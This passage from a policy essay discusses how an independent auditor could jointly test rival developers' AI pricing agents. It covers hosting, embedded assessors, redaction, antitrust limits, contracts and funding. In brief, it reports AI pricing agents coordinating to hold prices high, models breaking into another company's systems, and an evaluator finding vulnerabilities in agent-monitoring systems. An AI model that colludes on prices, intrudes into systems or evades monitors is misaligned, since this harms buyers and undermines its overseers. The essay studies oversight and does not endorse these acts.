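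Government institutes have more experience guarding secrets. Hurel and colleagues report that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its US counterpart, CAISI, reached voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers. This doesn't mean an institute can order a company to take part. CAISI may be a difficult host for a Chinese developer. Since 2025, its mandate has included looking for backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, so DeepSeek would have little reason to send it weights. A market test without DeepSeek would miss some of the strongest interactions that Lee found.

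An international body would be the natural host, and nuclear inspection offers a precedent. But no existing body has the servers, the staff and the right to demand models. The institutes' joint testing exercises show only that governments can agree on methods. States might also attack an internationally hosted facility, and current enclaves can't withstand attacks by states.

For a first audit, the most practical choice is probably a nonprofit auditor that designs the test and runs the market program. Each model would stay at its developer's own site, and a second auditor would check the scores. If the parties later want to reuse a secret test, they could rent space from a data centre with no stake in any developer and guard it together. UK AISI would be a reasonable alternative for developers willing to put their weights in Britain.

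### What outside assessors can see and publish

Since March 2026, some evaluators have worked inside developers' offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this an embedded assessment and compare it with resident inspection in banking, nuclear power and meat production. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, but they couldn't query the model involved.

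Both developers have since announced longer arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has started to receive "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

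A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The assessors' own announcements and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the four have different terms.

| Assessor | Host company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
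| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce has editorial control, but can publish nothing on internal-only models |
| METR | OpenAI | Model versions and records from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
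| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

None of these arrangements, as publicly described, lets an assessor run rival companies' models together. METR now works inside two competing developers, but under separate agreements.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors for OpenAI's programme but says that the programme falls short of a promise by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the assessor Transluce says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will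 publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Redaction would cause more trouble in a joint audit than it does now. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and in a joint audit those developers would be taking part. If three developers each independently redacted half the evidence, only an eighth of it would remain. That remainder would also be hard to follow, because B's prices make little sense without C's.

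METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work and calls it essential. Charnock and colleagues recommend narrow redaction rights, with the evaluator keeping editorial control. A joint audit can restrict redaction further, because the enclave automatically releases the scores listed in the manifest and no developer can edit them.

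The auditor's explanation of the scores would still need review. The auditor could handle statements by staff as Apollo Research does under its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. If B's engineers privately blamed a markup rule for the high prices, the auditor could check the rule in the enclave and publish what it found without relying on their word.

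### What competitors may tell one another

Competition law could stop a joint audit even if the technology worked perfectly. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. Companies can break these laws without agreeing on a price, since exchanging confidential plans can help them coordinate.

Laboratories compete to sell AI, so they shouldn't learn one another's release dates, costs or unreleased capabilities. The businesses that use their models as pricing agents compete to sell goods, and shouldn't see one another's markup rules. Testing with invented goods and costs reduces the risk, but B's system prompt may still contain a rule that a real wholesaler uses.

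Reid and colleagues propose a shared testing environment that gives all participants its measurements and results. This sharing may be harmless for agents that schedule deliveries, but for competing sellers it could show each company in detail how its rival sets prices. A joint audit of pricing agents therefore needs stricter limits on which measurements and results each company receives.

Companies planning a merger often use a clean team, a small group that sees both companies' confidential data and passes on only approved summaries. Its members are typically outside lawyers and consultants, and people who set prices or plan products can't join. In the market audit, the clean team would consist of the auditor's staff and perhaps an outside competition lawyer. It would read any transcripts released under the manifest, give each developer comments on its own agent, and publish combined figures.

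Staff movements could undo this separation. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors, limiting what they can take off site, and including cooling-off periods in their contracts, which would stop someone from leaving the auditor and immediately joining B. METR could assign different people to Anthropic and OpenAI, then use a third group for a joint test.

Combined figures don't always hide the individual ones. Suppose the auditor publishes an average quote of 130 for a market with one B seller and one C seller. If B knows that its own agent averaged 128, it can work out C's average:

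2 × 130 − 128 = 132

With five sellers, the same subtraction would give B only the average of four rivals. Until 2023, US authorities had a similar rule of thumb for health-care providers that exchanged price data. They normally wouldn't object if an outside party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. An audit of three developers could not have met these conditions, though an exchange that missed them wasn't necessarily illegal.

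The audit can reduce the risk by publishing rates of coordination instead of prices. But under the manifest described earlier, all four parties receive every line-up's score, so B would learn how two copies of C's model behave together. A stricter manifest would send each developer only the scores for line-ups that include its own model and release only one total to the public. The published result would then be less useful, because readers couldn't tell which line-up caused the problem.

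If the audit finds that B and C settle at 130, the two developers can't meet and agree to cap their markups at 10 percent, because that would be an agreement about prices. Each should work out its own fix with the auditor, and the auditor shouldn't pass one company's plan to the other.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

A lawsuit has made the laboratories' lawyers more cautious about any joint safety project. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work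 needn't wait for one.

A joint audit looks easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because testing products doesn't by itself reduce what anyone sells. It would be harder to defend if the developers promised one another to hold back any model that failed. The agreement should therefore cover only the test and leave each developer to decide alone whether to release its model. A regulator or marketplace could still refuse to admit a model that failed.

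For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most who answered opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. The developers could seek such guidance now, since the US Justice Department has a procedure for stating in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

A US law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, might also help. It has courts weigh a joint research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, instead of condemning the venture outright. A venture that has notified the authorities faces ordinary damages rather than triple damages if it loses in court. The protection doesn't cover exchanges of price and cost information that the research doesn't need, which is another reason to keep system prompts inside the enclaves. It is unclear whether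 a court would treat an audit as a research venture.

### Contracts written for one developer

Ordinary testing contracts could prohibit the auditor from running the market. The confidentiality terms that OpenAI published in 2025 bar testers from disclosing an unreleased model's outputs to others. If B used the same terms, the auditor would break its contract with B in the first round by showing B's quotes to C's model.

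The terms also let a tester use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. An auditor with such a contract couldn't use B's quotes to assess how C reacts to them. Some of these duties end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected as long as they remain secret. The contract's terms are also confidential, so the auditor might not be allowed to show C what it had promised B.

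The standard terms of service for public models commonly forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. An auditor that only measures prices isn't doing that, but B would come much closer to doing so if it received full transcripts of C's replies and then improved its own agent. The parties would do better to sign one agreement that replaces their separate terms during the audit. It would allow each model to read the others' outputs during a run, forbid anyone to train on them, and specify who may keep the logs.

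The agreement should also cover court demands for audit records. Charnock and colleagues warn that documents shared with an assessor may become subject to compelled disclosure. If an audit found evidence that two pricing agents coordinate, lawyers for customers who had overpaid would want it. A confidentiality agreement wouldn't override a court order, so the simplest protection is for the enclave to delete transcripts that nobody needs. The parties would have to agree on this before the audit, since deleting evidence after a dispute begins could be unlawful.

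### What current rules require

Governments and developers have recently strengthened requirements for outside assessment, but none of the main rules requires rival developers to include their models in the same test.

| Rule | What it provides | How close it comes to a joint audit |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign must have qualified independent evaluators test their models | Each developer arranges tests of its own model |
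| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, request access to it and appoint independent experts | The Commission might obtain access to several models, but the article doesn't provide for a shared test |
| Illinois law SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit each year | The audit checks compliance with the developer's own duties under the law |
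| White House accord | Companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators | The pledge concerns each company's own safety arrangements |

The Commission's power under Article 92 comes closest. The Commission can use it to check whether a company is complying with the Act when the company's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks. It can get access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. If the Commission suspected that two models were dangerous together, it could perhaps open an evaluation of each and appoint the same experts for both. The experts' authority to then connect the models is untested, and the developers would probably challenge it in court.

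The voluntary White House accord has the nearest deadline. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. If several companies hired the same auditor, it would be well placed to propose a joint test, but each company would still have to agree.

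Competition authorities may have stronger powers over pricing. They can demand documents from the businesses that deploy the agents and, in many countries, can study a whole market without accusing anyone. An authority that obtained every seller's system prompts and price records would have much of what the auditor in the example wants. It would still need the models to find out what happens when one seller's price changes, and few authorities have the engineers to run them.

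### Why a developer would join or refuse

No rule compels a joint audit, so each developer will weigh what it might gain against what it might lose. A clean result could help B sell its agent to cautious customers. B would also learn whether a rival's model can draw its own into coordination. More broadly, *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants discussed how companies may be more willing to hold back if they have credible evidence about what their competitors are doing.

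B also has strong reasons to refuse. The audit exposes it to some risk of theft, takes up its engineers' time and could bring bad publicity. A developer may get the blame for an effect that another model caused, as Google or DeepSeek could have argued about Lee's results. A developer whose model tends to undercut its rivals has more reason to volunteer than one whose model tends to keep prices high, so a voluntary audit may miss the models that most need testing.

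If one of four developers refuses to join, the audit loses 22 of its 40 line-ups, or 55 percent. The auditor could instead test that company's public model through its interface, if the terms of service allow it, and label those results as weaker evidence. This would reduce the benefit of refusing, because the company would still appear in the report.

Marketplaces have the most direct way to bring developers in. If joint tests were a condition of entry, as Reid and colleagues propose, a developer that refused would lose access to the platform's customers. But the platform's incentives may be mixed. A 5 percent commission would earn it 6.50 on a batch that sells for 130 and only 5.25 on one that sells for 105. Buyers have a clearer interest in finding collusion, so a large buyer such as a supermarket chain or a government purchasing agency might be a better sponsor of the requirement.

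### Who would pay

A first audit wouldn't cost much by industry standards. On the earlier estimates, renting the GPUs would cost about $10,700 and adapting three developers' software about $360,000. The auditor's staff, lawyers, code reviewers and guards would add to that, possibly several times as much. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, about a thousand times the estimate for computing and software.

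It is harder to decide whose money the auditor can take without losing its independence, and assessors currently take different approaches. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally charges a fair market price, refuses payment that depends on the outcome and accepts no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

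Pooling the auditor's fees suits a joint audit because the participants have opposing interests. If three developers each pay a third, none is the auditor's only customer, and a decision that favours one will annoy the other two. All three would still benefit from a lenient test, so a buyer or public agency should also contribute to the pool and help choose the auditor.

Bak-Coleman argues that evaluators may soften a report to keep their access for future audits, and AEF-1 can't prevent that. The developers could reduce the pressure by committing to several audits at once and paying the whole fee to an independent escrow agent before the first run. A developer that disliked its score could still leave but wouldn't get its money back.

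Donations let the auditor avoid taking money from the companies it tests, but donors can also have a financial interest in the results. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In a joint audit, a donor with shares in C would have a reason to want B to fail. The auditor should publish its own relevant holdings and its donors', and refuse money from donors who won't disclose theirs.
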